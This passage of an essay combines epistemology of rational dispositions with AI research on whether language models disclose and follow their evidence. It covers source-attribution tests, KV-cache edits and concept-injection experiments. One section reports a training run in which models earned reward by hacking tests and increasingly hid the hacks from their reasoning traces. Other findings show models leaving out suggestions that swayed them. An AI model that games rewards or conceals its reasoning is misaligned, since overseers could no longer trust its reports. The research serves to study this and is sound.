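- They counted it as non-influential if the model had given a different answer, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four new runs.
- They dropped cases in which the model gave the suggested answer in exactly two of them.

A model makes an omission when it leaves out a suggestion that influenced its answer, and a false attribution when it names one that didn't. Zhou and colleagues measured both errors with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model names and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves unnamed. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, as does one that always names the user. Plain accuracy would have given a high score to a model that always writes "none", because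 suggestions seldom change the answers of the most capable models. Even on the questions about misconceptions, wrong suggestions swayed these models at most 11.8% of the time.

The eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows five of them, along with a small open model before and after the training that Zhou and colleagues developed.

| Model | Influential suggestions named | Non-influential suggestions named | Balanced accuracy |
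|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Most of the models generally did not cite suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini cited the user nearly as often when the suggestion had made no difference as when it had. Results also depended on the source of the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited only 8% of influential user suggestions, but it cited an answer key in the developer's instructions in 92% of the cases where the key was influential, and never when it wasn't.

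To build the training data, the researchers collected a model's own responses and rewrote only the last line to match the result of the removal test. If the model would have given a different answer without the suggestion, the new line named the suggestion; otherwise it was "none". On a separate set of 105 trivia questions, the scores of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Qwen3 8B stayed at 0.50 when the corrected lines were shuffled among the training examples, so its gain didn't come merely from learning the format. It scored only 0.51 when the prompt stated the criterion and it received no training.

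The trained models could have simply named the user whenever the answer matched the suggestion. That rule works quite well overall, because a model seldom gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion swayed it. It does not help on the matching answers alone, since it would name the user every time. On those answers, Qwen3 8B's score still rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

The skill didn't transfer evenly to other sources. Training Qwen3 8B on user suggestions alone lowered its score for search tool results from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on several sources at once fixed that, but hardly helped with notes in the developer's instructions.

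The remaining mistakes give evidence of how well models can identify what is stored in their own weights. In 32 of 50 omissions that the researchers examined, the trained Qwen3 8B took its answer from the supplied information but presented it as its own knowledge, and was wrong about what it would have said without that information. Both kinds of error were more common on questions where its knowledge was weak.

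Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models introspect. A model may just have learned to estimate which questions it can answer without help. Accurate estimates would be enough for the tourist.

### Why naming a source isn't depending on it

Readers normally use a citation to find support for a claim. The museum's page supports "Yes" whether or not the model needed it, so "according to the museum's website" can be a good citation but a false account of how the model reached its answer. Sometimes a model also agrees with the tourist's hunch and then cites a page it would otherwise have ignored.

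Suppose the tourist says, "I think it's open on Mondays," and the model agrees. This should make the tourist more confident only if the model would have said so without the remark, because otherwise it is just repeating what the tourist said.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, compared the sources a model cites with the ones that affect its output. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B questions about audio clips and had it cite the relevant seconds. They then silenced those seconds and measured how much more this lowered the probability of the model's own response than silencing the same number of random seconds did. The extra drop was 0.040 nats per token, compared with 0.100 for the seconds that had mattered most when removed one at a time. The model's citations were therefore better than random but missed much of what it had relied on. It did better with documents made of text and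 images, where the corresponding figures for single sentences were 0.349 and 0.404.

The removal test, too, can miss influential evidence. Suppose two retrieved pages both list Monday, and either would be enough to make the model answer "Yes". Removing either page alone leaves the answer unchanged, so the test counts both as non-influential, even though the model would answer "No" if both were gone. The same happens when a page agrees with what the model has stored in its weights. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. Under their definition, a correct "none" means that the model would have given the same answer without the information, but it may still have used the information heavily.

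### Where a report about sources comes from

The tourist might ask the model, "Did you get that from the page, or did you know it already?" *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) investigated what the model's reply depends on. The model might reread the page, judge whether the answer fits what its weights retain, or use some trace of how it produced the answer.

The researchers' method uses the key-value cache. As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer, and uses them to process later tokens. The entries for a question depend on all the text before it, so "What is the capital of France?" produces different entries after a document about France than after one about Canada. The researchers edited these entries after the model had answered and before they asked it about the source.

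In each run, the models read a one-sentence document and then answered a question about the capital of France. If the document named Tokyo as the capital of France, they answered "Tokyo" and reported that the answer came from the context. If it was about the capital of Canada, they answered "Paris" and reported using their own knowledge.

In the first set of edits, the researchers deleted the document's entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document. No report changed in any of the four models. A model that had answered "Tokyo" still attributed the answer to the document, even when the document had been replaced with an irrelevant one that the model could quote correctly. Adding a supporting document after a model had answered from memory did not change its report either.

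The researchers then took two runs in which a model answered the same question with "Paris", once after a supporting document and once after an irrelevant one. They copied the entries for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. In all four models, every eligible report changed to match the run the entries came from. Copying entries between runs with the same kind of document changed no reports.

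The reply therefore depends on a state the model formed while answering, not on a fresh comparison between the answer and the page. The same state is also connected to the choice of source. In the two smaller models, the researchers shifted the stored values in a direction associated with supporting documents, or in the opposite direction, while the model was still answering. This switched between 51% and 85% of answers from one source to the other, even though the instructions favoured the original source.

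These results don't show how often such reports are correct, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report before any edit. That was 92% to 100% of runs in most conditions, but only 81% to 82% for one model with irrelevant documents. The perfect scores show what changes a report that began as expected. The researchers make no claim about accuracy in general. Their experiments used four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, one wording of the source question and mostly one-sentence documents.

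The expected report is also in some tension with the removal test. When the document gave Paris as the capital, the model was expected to report that its answer came from the context. Yet the researchers had checked that the models answer "Paris" without any informative document. Under the removal test, the document was therefore non-influential and the expected report was a false attribution. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the state they found records that a supporting document was available or that the model used it. If it records only availability, a model's report could be poor evidence about its reasoning even when it is quite good evidence about its context.

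### The dispute over introspection

Most researchers require more for introspection than a report that depends on an internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must also influence the description without going through the model's own output, because a model that notices its own strange sentences is learning about itself as any reader could. Finally, the model must internally represent that it is in the state before reporting it. A model with an impulse to say "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with that word without recognising anything about itself.

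Lindsey tested whether several Claude models could detect concepts added to their internal states. To obtain a pattern for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's state after a request to talk about dust and subtracted the average state for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern while the model read a prompt explaining that researchers might inject a thought and asking whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported the injection before writing the word, so it hadn't inferred the injection from its own text. None of the deployed models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

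Adding the pattern during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make the model more likely to say yes, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain these results well. Lindsey also tested whether the pattern pushed the model toward mentioning dust, with "yes" as the easiest way to bring it up. The changed prompt required a model that noticed nothing to discuss a concept of its own choice, so it could mention dust either way. The detection rate was still 18%, so this explanation doesn't fit well either.

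Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model can tell whose words are in the conversation. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's state before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that a model can use its earlier state, and not only the transcript, to judge whether it intended a word. Someone who alters that state can therefore make the model claim words it did not choose.

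Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think such conclusions are premature. For them, introspection requires privileged access, where the model couldn't have found the answer from its input alone, and a representation of another internal state. Lindsey's test meets the first requirement, since nothing in the text reveals the injection. But it may not meet the second, because a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in the network became unusually large could also detect injections without representing anything about the network's thoughts.

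The researchers tested this worry with trials that had no injection but in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results on the original task, but they also reported injected thoughts in these new trials. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly denied that anyone had intervened. The models may have been detecting only that something was odd.

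This is a serious problem for the claim that models detect changes to their internal states as such. It is less clear how it explains why models name concepts correctly, because a general sense of oddness has nothing to do with dust in particular. But the injected pattern also pushes the model toward the word, so oddness and that push together might be enough. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect. Lindsey describes failure as the norm.

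Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which other researchers had measured how strongly a model's internal state favoured a fact from its weights, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contained a contrary claim, such as that it is Rome. Those researchers sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level. For facts from the weights, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier that received only the models' initial numbers for "France" and "Rome", before any processing of the prompt, was right 50% and 57% of the time. The models could therefore have been guessing from the names, which would work if, perhaps, they hold facts about famous places more firmly.

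*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that rules out this sort of guessing. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, which the researchers calculated from its internal state using an undisclosed rule. An observer with the full text couldn't have worked out what the score measured. Four open models showed no reliable control over the score. But controlling a state is harder than reporting one, so this is only weak evidence that models can't report their states accurately.

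An accurate guess may be all the tourist needs. Someone who knows the population of a small foreign town can reasonably say, "I must have read that somewhere," without remembering the occasion. But such guesses go wrong in unusual cases, as when an obscure museum's hours appear on thousands of websites and the model has memorized them. A model that guessed based on the museum's fame would wrongly credit the page.

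### When a reasoning trace stops disclosing

Evaluators often read a model's reasoning trace to find out what the model relied on. A trace is faithful if the considerations in it are the ones that affected the answer. Zhou and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which found that models leave influential cues out of their traces but mention misleading hints more often there than in their final answers. The trace can therefore be a better source than the answer for what influenced the model, even if it is incomplete.

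Making a model's reasoning trace more informative doesn't necessarily make its final answer more informative. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to acknowledge in its reasoning when a suggestion was affecting it. These acknowledgements had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the line at the end of the final answer stayed at 0.50, no better than chance, so the improvement didn't help anyone who saw only the answer.

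Training can also make a model's reasoning trace less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training acts directly on the trace. Google analysed an existing training run for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

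If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a modest improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

The run was small and not part of any production model. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, so that pressure is the likely cause of the difference.

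The same thing could happen with evidence. If raters marked down traces that mentioned a user's hunch, a model could learn to stop mentioning hunches while still following them. A mention of the hunch would still be some evidence that the model used it, since nearly two-thirds of the hacks in Google's run were still visible at the end. A trace that left the hunch out would be much weaker evidence that the model had ignored it, and an evaluator would have to know how the engineers had trained the model to judge how much weaker. The removal test, which reruns the question without the hunch, avoids this problem because it uses only the model's answers.

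## Following from a good disposition

A model that can't tell what its evidence is may still have a general tendency to follow it. People are often in this position. A careful reader may hold sensible opinions without being able to list the sources behind them, and when such a reader gets something wrong, we tend to attribute the mistake to a lapse or bad luck. Williamson's dispositional standard is a precise version of our habit of asking what a rational person would believe.

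### What a rational person would believe

A human belief meets the standard if someone disposed to follow the evidence would hold it in the same circumstances with the same evidence. Williamson compares this to using role models. Someone unsure of the right thing to do may find it easier to imagine what Nelson Mandela would do than to apply a moral principle.

The imagined person has to be rational in the circumstances in question. A man who is sensible when sober may start a fight when drunk, but that doesn't make starting a fight the rational thing for a drunk man to do. The imagined person should also be more rational than ordinary people, but not so perfect that they would have proved Fermat's Last Theorem at once. With language models, it is harder to say how much better the imagined system should be. A system with unlimited computing power would have solved the harder ProteinWorld cases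 immediately, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run code. We can't tell from the standard alone which of them to compare a model with.

The dispositional standard always agrees with the evidence-matching standard only if the following equivalence principle is true:

The evidence supports p if and only if someone disposed to follow the evidence would believe p in the same circumstances with the same evidence.

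Williamson thinks that people rely on this principle without noticing. They call a belief rational sometimes because the evidence supports it and sometimes because a rational person would hold it, and they treat the two verdicts as one. The verdicts can differ because someone disposed to follow the evidence may fail to follow it in a particular case. They seem equivalent if we infer from the disposition that the person will follow the evidence in this case, and so will believe p exactly when the evidence supports p.

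### The brain scrambler

To show that the principle itself is false, and not just that the argument for it fails, Williamson imagines a device whose waves occasionally change the contents of a person's unconscious working memory. The waves do no lasting damage, but they cause errors in some calculations, so a victim might confidently announce that 17 + 29 = 33.

Innocent is a rational person and an excellent mathematician. While the scrambler is pointing at her, she considers the number 179 and concludes that it both is and is not prime. She would normally notice the contradiction, but the scrambler's waves also disrupt her checking. Williamson assumes that the device works deterministically, so any other competent mathematician who began the same calculation under the same waves would make the same errors.

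A well-disposed reasoner in Innocent's circumstances would therefore believe the contradiction. But no evidence can support a contradiction, because it is inconsistent with any evidence and always has probability zero. Innocent's belief meets the dispositional standard but not the evidence-matching standard.

The principle also fails in the other direction. The scrambler could stop Innocent from accepting a tautology, such as that 179 either is or is not prime. Every body of evidence entails this tautology and gives it a probability of 1, but a well-disposed reasoner exposed to the scrambler's waves would not believe it.

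Williamson answers the doubt that anyone could believe such a blatant contradiction by pointing out that Innocent acts on it, for example in a mathematics test on which her career depends. The argument works just as well with her wrong conclusions about the job candidates, if her evidence rules those conclusions out. Contradictions are the clearest case because choosing a different theory of evidence can't rescue the principle. They also show that incoherence, normally a sign of bad dispositions, can come from a good disposition under interference.

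### Why the disposition has to be internal

The argument works only if Innocent keeps her good disposition while the scrambler is on. Williamson thinks she does, just as a fragile vase stays fragile in bubble wrap. He also compares her to someone doing a long calculation on paper while a prankster secretly replaces some of the figures. In each case, the disposition shows itself again as soon as the interference stops.

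This is plausible if the disposition depends only on what the person is like inside. But some dispositions also depend on the surroundings. Castles became more vulnerable when gunpowder arrived, although their walls had not changed. If the disposition to follow evidence also depended on the surroundings, the scrambler would take it away. Innocent would then no longer be a well-disposed reasoner, and we could learn nothing from her belief about what such a reasoner would believe.

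Williamson shows that this reply creates a problem for his opponents, though he doesn't claim to settle the matter. They usually hold that a brain in a vat, deceived by a lifelike illusion, is rational to believe that it has hands. But if bad surroundings can remove a good disposition, they can no longer safely assume that the brain in the vat has one.

The closest counterpart to the scrambler in a language model is a corrupted internal state, though this is only an analogy. Suppose a hardware fault changes some of the numbers that a model computes while processing the museum's page, and the model answers "No", as if the page listed the museum as closed on Mondays. The page is still in the context and the weights are unchanged. In a new session, the model answers "Yes". If the model has a disposition to follow its evidence, the fault seems to have blocked that disposition temporarily. Retraining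 the model to ignore web pages would instead have removed the disposition.

The analogy is weakest when we compare the model with other systems. Williamson can stipulate that the waves would mislead every competent mathematician in the same way. But the numbers inside one network have no fixed counterparts in a network with a different design, so there may be no fact about how another system would answer with "the same" fault. We could describe the fault by its effect, as a misreading of the Monday row, and then a well-disposed system would presumably also answer "No". We would also have to assume that the fault did not change the model's evidence, which is reasonable if the evidence is the text in the context, but not if it includes the model's internal state.

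### Having a disposition and manifesting it

In *Two Questions, One Answer* (2019), Mueller argues that Williamson's version of the dispositional standard isn't faithful to the idea behind it. Mueller instead proposes that it is rational to believe a claim if and only if someone manifesting (actually exercising) the disposition to follow the evidence would believe it.

With this change, the two standards coincide. Manifesting a disposition to follow the evidence means following the evidence, so anyone who manifests the disposition will believe what the evidence supports. Innocent has the disposition but isn't manifesting it, which makes her a poor guide to what is rational. Someone who did manifest it would conclude that 179 is prime. The model with the hardware fault would be an equally poor guide, and its "No" would fail both standards.

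One objection is that this makes the dispositional standard trivial. If manifesting the disposition just means believing what the evidence supports, then on the new version a belief is rational if someone who believed what the evidence supports would hold it, which is equivalent to the evidence-matching standard.

Mueller's complaint about faithfulness provides an answer. We imagine a rational person because we expect that person to respond well to the evidence, so following the person's lapses would defeat the purpose. If the two questions have one answer, as Mueller's title implies, a correct account should give the same answer to both. The question about the rational person could still be worth asking because it is sometimes easier to answer, as it was with Mandela.

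This is a good defence of the new version as a way of finding out what the evidence supports. It is a weaker reason to give up Williamson's version, which lets us state a different truth about Innocent, that she did as well as any good reasoner would have in her place.

The new version also has a problem with the words "in the same circumstances". Innocent's circumstances include the scrambler, and Williamson has stipulated that no competent mathematician could do that calculation without error while the scrambler is on. So we must either imagine the case without the scrambler, which changes the circumstances, or ask what someone would believe if they calculated without error, which the circumstances rule out.

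Mueller's replacement also depends on what "manifest" means. Lasonen-Aarnio uses the word more broadly in *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*. A man disposed to avoid cold water might jump into an icy lake because he is in high spirits and among certain friends. On her view, the jump can still manifest his dispositions, such as a taste for new experiences. If Innocent's mistake also manifests her dispositions in combination with the waves, Mueller's replacement needs a narrower sense, in which a disposition is manifested only when it achieves its usual result.

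### The right conclusion by a bad rule

A model that answers "Yes" to everything can meet both of Williamson's standards, because neither depends on how a thinker reached a belief. Williamson points out this limitation himself.

Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, illustrates this with two men who both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. Mr. Ponens uses the valid rule modus ponens, while Mr. F.A. Lacy uses a rule that Turri calls modus profusus:

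- Modus ponens: from "if A, then B" and "A", infer B.
- Modus profusus: from any two premises, infer anything at all.

Lacy's evidence entails his conclusion, and he drew it from that evidence alone. But he could equally have concluded that the Pistons would win, and he isn't justified in believing his conclusion.

Philosophers describe this difference as one between propositional justification, which is having good enough reasons to believe something, and doxastic justification, which is believing it in a justified way. On a common view, a person who has good reasons needs only to base the belief on them for it to be doxastically justified. Turri argues that this condition is too weak because Lacy meets it while using good reasons badly, much as a carpenter can build a bad deck with the finest tools and timber.

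A language model could make Lacy's mistake by always answering in line with the last sentence of its context. If the museum's page comes last and lists Monday, the model will answer "Yes". The page supports this answer, and the removal test would correctly show that the answer depended on the page. But the model would also have followed an advertisement if that had come last. Knowing which evidence produced an answer is therefore not enough to show that the model used the evidence well.

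On Wedgwood's account in *Doxastic Rationality*, Lacy lacks a rational disposition. Wedgwood borrows from Aristotle's account of justice, on which a wicked person who does what justice requires because it happens to suit a wicked plan isn't acting justly. Similarly, to hold a belief rationally, a thinker must manifest a disposition that tends, and not by accident, to produce rational beliefs. The disposition must also show itself in its characteristic way, by producing a belief that is rational to a significant degree, and Innocent does not meet this last condition.

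| Belief | Evidence supports it | A well-disposed reasoner would hold it | The thinker holds it rationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponens: the Spurs will win | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lacy: the Spurs will win | Yes | Yes | No |
| Innocent: 179 is and is not prime | No | Yes | No |

Wedgwood thinks a belief can be rational even if it doesn't rest on evidence that the thinker still has. He believes that his paternal grandmother's name at birth was Diana Hawkshaw, but he has no memory of anyone telling him. The belief is part of his long-standing picture of the world, and he thinks he holds it rationally. A model that answers "Ulaanbaatar" from its weights is in a similar position. The lack of an identifiable source doesn't make the answer irrational, provided that the model's way of recalling facts is good.

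### The best disposition available

Good dispositions can lead someone away from what the evidence supports even when nothing interferes with them. Wedgwood discusses an example by the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. Before doing any calculation, it seems reasonable to have a credence of 0.1 that the trillionth digit of π is a 2. But which digit it is is a mathematical fact, so on standard theories of probability the claim has a probability of either 0 or 1 on any evidence, and a credence of 0.1 can't be right.

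Someone who jumped straight to the correct digit with complete confidence would match the evidence, but only by luck. Wedgwood suggests that the best disposition available to us gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1. We can use the Brier score to compare this with giving each of them 0.5:

0.1 for each digit: (1 − 0.1)² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90

0.5 for each digit: (1 − 0.5)² + 9 × 0.5² = 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.50

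So the credence of 0.1 isn't perfectly rational, but a thinker can hold it rationally, because a belief counts as rationally held if the disposition that produced it is good enough. Wedgwood ranks dispositions by the expected rationality of the attitudes they produce. A disposition that is certain to produce attitudes that are 80% rational is better than one with an even chance of producing attitudes that are 90% or 60% rational, whose average is 75%.

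Whether a disposition is good enough depends on what the thinker can do. If a model has no tools and no room to reason, assigning probability 0.1 to each digit may be the best it can do. The same answer would show a worse disposition in a model that could look the digit up in a table.

### Success without a good disposition

Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes succeeding from manifesting good dispositions, whether success means believing the truth, having knowledge or matching one's evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio's *Perspectives and Good Dispositions* uses a well-known case in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as the water rises. Your evidence favours neither shaft. If you block their shaft, you save all ten. If you block the other, they all drown, and if you block neither, one drowns.

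Blocking the right shaft would save all ten miners, but you could do it only by luck. Picking a shaft at random saves five on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Many philosophers say you should block neither because you should do what is best according to your evidence, which doesn't include the miners' location. Lasonen-Aarnio instead argues that no feasible disposition, meaning one possible for someone with your cognitive make-up in that situation, would lead you to the right shaft whichever one the miners were in. She calls this approach "feasibilism" in a later book, *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible* (2026), written as Maria Lasonen.

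Her main example about belief involves higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged one's other evidence. Lobelia is working through real forensic cases in a mountain hut. She weighs the evidence in one of them correctly and comes to know that Penelope committed the crime. A friend who is a doctor of expedition medicine then examines her and tells her that she has hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while making it seem fine. The friend is wrong, because people don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude. Lobelia keeps her belief despite the diagnosis.

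Lobelia's belief is true, and the doctor's warning has no obvious bearing on whether Penelope is guilty. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that Lobelia may still know that Penelope did it. The problem is the disposition she shows by ignoring the warning. No ordinary person could be disposed to ignore such warnings only when the warnings are mistaken, because hypoxic reasoning feels fine to the person doing it. Climbers check their knots every time for a similar reason. They can't be disposed to check only after making a mistake, since they don't notice the mistake until they check.

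To compare dispositions, Lasonen-Aarnio gives each one a score:

score(D) = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + wₙ × vₙ

Each v is the value of what the disposition D produces in one kind of case, and each w is the weight of that kind of case. The weights sum to 1 and depend on how normal the cases are, not on how closely they resemble what actually happened. For Lobelia, the relevant cases are those in which an expert gives her this sort of warning.

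Suppose that a true belief is worth 1, a false belief −2 and suspending judgement 0. Also suppose that four-fifths of the beliefs that hypoxic people form about such cases are false. The columns of weights cover a warning that is right 90% of the time, as in Lasonen-Aarnio's illustration, and a weaker warning that there was a 10% chance of hypoxia.

| Case | Value of keeping the belief | Weight, strong warning | Weight, weak warning |
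|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, true belief | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Flawed reasoning, true belief | 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| False belief | −2 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Score for keeping the belief | | −1.16 | 0.76 |

Suspending judgement scores 0 in both columns, so it is the better response to the strong warning but the worse response to the weak one. The exact values matter little for the strong warning. As long as a false belief is worse than a true one is good, suspending judgement is better whenever at least half of the relevant beliefs are false. The values matter much more for weaker warnings, and Lasonen-Aarnio allows them to vary with the practical consequences of being wrong.

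Suppose a model correctly adds up an invoice, but the developer then mistakenly tells it that a fault has been corrupting its arithmetic. If the model ignores the message, its total is right, but the same disposition would lead it to keep wrong totals whenever such messages were accurate. Unlike Lobelia, the model may be able to repeat the sum with a calculator, which would be better than either keeping the total or withholding it. Experiments in which users challenge correct answers test a related disposition, although a bare "Are you sure?" is much weaker evidence of a fault than the developer's message.

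### Evidence that misleads about itself

Even following the evidence can be a matter of luck. Lasonen-Aarnio argues in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* that evidence can mislead people about what it supports. Someone's evidence may make a claim likely while also making it likely that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If rationality just means matching the evidence, this person should believe the claim and also believe that the evidence doesn't support it.

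That combination, known as epistemic akrasia, seems clearly irrational to many philosophers. Lasonen-Aarnio denies that rationality always forbids it, and she explains why it looks bad by again separating success from disposition. The akratic person may have matched the evidence perfectly, but shows a disposition to respond badly to reasons that are normally conclusive and easy to see.

This answer lets her keep the evidence-matching standard without exceptions. But it also means we sometimes have to tell people that their beliefs fit the evidence exactly and that they are open to criticism for holding them.

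### Does self-doubt change what one ought to believe?

In *Dispossessing Defeat*, González de Prado thinks we can avoid that drawback in cases of self-doubt. In his example, Jane works out that she owes her friend Olga $55. She then learns that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her arithmetic unreliable in ways she can't notice. In fact, the pill hasn't worked and her calculation is correct. Her premises still entail that she owes $55, so her reasons are as strong as before.

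According to González de Prado, though, Jane no longer possesses those reasons. To possess a reason, a person must know the relevant fact and be in a position to use it competently. A physicist who sees certain tracks in a bubble chamber has a reason to believe that a particular interaction took place, but a layperson who sees them does not. Jane is now like the layperson. If she kept trusting her calculation, she would show an unreliable disposition, like a basketball player who shoots accurately but takes every shot, even those likely to be blocked. What she ought to believe depends on the reasons she possesses, so she ought to withhold judgement.

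He also describes a coroner who finds type O negative blood in samples from a crime scene and then learns that 95% of the samples in the laboratory are contaminated with that type. Even if these samples are clean, the coroner should retract the finding. This example is less helpful than it looks, because contamination bears directly on whether the blood came from the crime scene, whereas Jane's pill has no bearing on how much she owes.

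Jane may still have a weaker reason. If calculations made after taking the pill are right 80% of the time, the fact that hers came to $55 is a reason for a fairly high credence in that figure.

Lasonen-Aarnio and González de Prado agree that someone like Jane would be open to criticism for carrying on as before, but they disagree about whether the warning changes what her evidence supports. In the invoice case, Lasonen-Aarnio could say that the model's total still matches the evidence and that only its disposition is bad. On González de Prado's view, the calculation is no longer among the reasons the model possesses, so keeping the total also fails the evidence-matching standard.

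His view fits ordinary judgements better, since most people would tell Jane that she shouldn't believe the figure yet. But it does so by making possession of evidence depend on competence, which is itself a kind of disposition. It also doesn't restore the equivalence principle. One could perhaps argue that Innocent doesn't possess the reasons that the scrambler prevents her from using, and so isn't required to believe what they entail. That would help with the true claims she fails to believe, but not with the contradiction, because no set of reasons, however small, supports a contradiction.

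### Following the evidence and being right

A disposition to follow evidence is easy to confuse with a tendency to be right. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process, roughly one that produces more true beliefs than false ones. Siscoe's *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions* sets out three problems for this theory.

- A patient has a brain lesion that causes the belief that they have a brain lesion. A doctor runs tests and mistakenly tells the patient that there is no lesion, but the patient can't shake the belief. The process is perfectly reliable, yet the belief is unjustified.
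- A demon deceives someone whose experiences are exactly like ours. That person's beliefs seem as justified as ours, although the processes behind them are completely unreliable.
- Someone looks out at night and sees a street lamp fifty feet away. The process is very reliable if we describe it as seeing large objects at fifty feet, but much less so if we describe it as seeing things at fifty feet in the dark. The theory doesn't tell us which description to use. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

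Several philosophers, including Lasonen-Aarnio, have hoped to do better by appealing to dispositions instead of processes, but Siscoe argues that this doesn't help. On every major theory of dispositions, the lesion gives the patient a disposition to believe the truth, because the belief is true whenever the lesion is there. The demon's victim lacks such a disposition if we look at the closest possible situations, since the demon is at work in those too. Looking only at normal conditions raises another problem, because good sources are occasionally wrong even in normal conditions. For example, a reader of a reputable newspaper may justifiably believe a report about a psychological finding that later turns out to be false.

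Some of this doesn't apply to Lasonen-Aarnio's account in *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*. She doesn't weight cases by closeness, and her scores are averages, so a good disposition can produce some false beliefs even in normal conditions. The lesion is a harder problem for her if success means believing the truth, because a disposition that is never wrong will get an excellent score.

The problem disappears if success means following the evidence. The patient has a doctor's report and test results that count against the belief, and someone disposed to follow the evidence would give up the belief. The newspaper reader is following good evidence that happens to be misleading. Wedgwood likewise requires dispositions to be reliable at producing rational attitudes rather than true ones. Williamson's standard also concerns a disposition to follow evidence, so the lesion case is not a counterexample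 to it.

The generality problem is harder to solve. Wedgwood replies that a disposition is already general, because it links a type of situation to a type of response, and that the context of a discussion can narrow down which cases matter. This gives us a place to look for an answer, but people can still disagree about which cases are normal or relevant. Evaluators of language models face the same difficulty when they choose test cases.

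Suppose that engineers train a model on the correct opening hours of every museum, and that it answers from memory even when retrieved pages list different hours. Like the patient with the lesion, it is nearly always right but ignores contrary reports. Another model reads every page carefully and weighs it sensibly, but someone has filled the web with convincing forgeries. This second model is often wrong, yet it is disposed to follow its evidence and the first is not. An accuracy test would favour the first model as long as the museums kept the same hours.

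## Measuring a model's dispositions

An evaluator can change the hours listed on museums' pages to distinguish a model that reads the pages carefully from one that has memorized every museum's hours. Only the model that reads carefully will give the new hours.

To apply Williamson's dispositional standard, we have to find out which systems are well disposed so that we can use them as role models. Whether a model holds its answer rationally, in Wedgwood's sense, also depends directly on the model's own dispositions.

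### One answer and the dispositions behind it

Suppose the museum's page says it is open on Mondays, and a model whose weights favour "closed" answers "Yes" when asked whether it is open that day. The model may have followed its most reliable source, it may have copied the last sentence of its context, or it may always say "Yes". The table shows how a model with each of these dispositions, or with a disposition to answer from its weights, would answer in four test cases.

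| Test case | Follows the most reliable source | Follows the last sentence | Always says "Yes" | Answers from its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page lists Monday and comes last | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The page lists Monday, but an old forum post saying "closed on Mondays" comes last | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The page lists the museum as closed on Mondays and comes last | No | No | Yes | No |
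| The page lists Monday and comes last, but the question is "Is it closed on Mondays?" | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A "Yes" in the first case rules out only the model that answers from its weights. The four cases together separate all four dispositions.

Models sample their answers, so each case needs many runs. Three wrong answers in 100 runs look like lapses, while 50 would suggest that the model has no settled way of handling the case. Even 100 correct answers are limited evidence of reliability, since a model that errs 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting them all right.

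Repeating the prompt leaves the context unchanged, so a model that copies the last sentence will pass the first case every time. Rewording the question shows whether the answer depends on the wording, and changing the evidence shows whether it depends on what the evidence supports. Reversing the evidence is often more revealing than the removal test, which deletes it. If a model relies on pages, a page that lists the museum as closed should change its answer, even if its weights favour "open".

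### The generality problem

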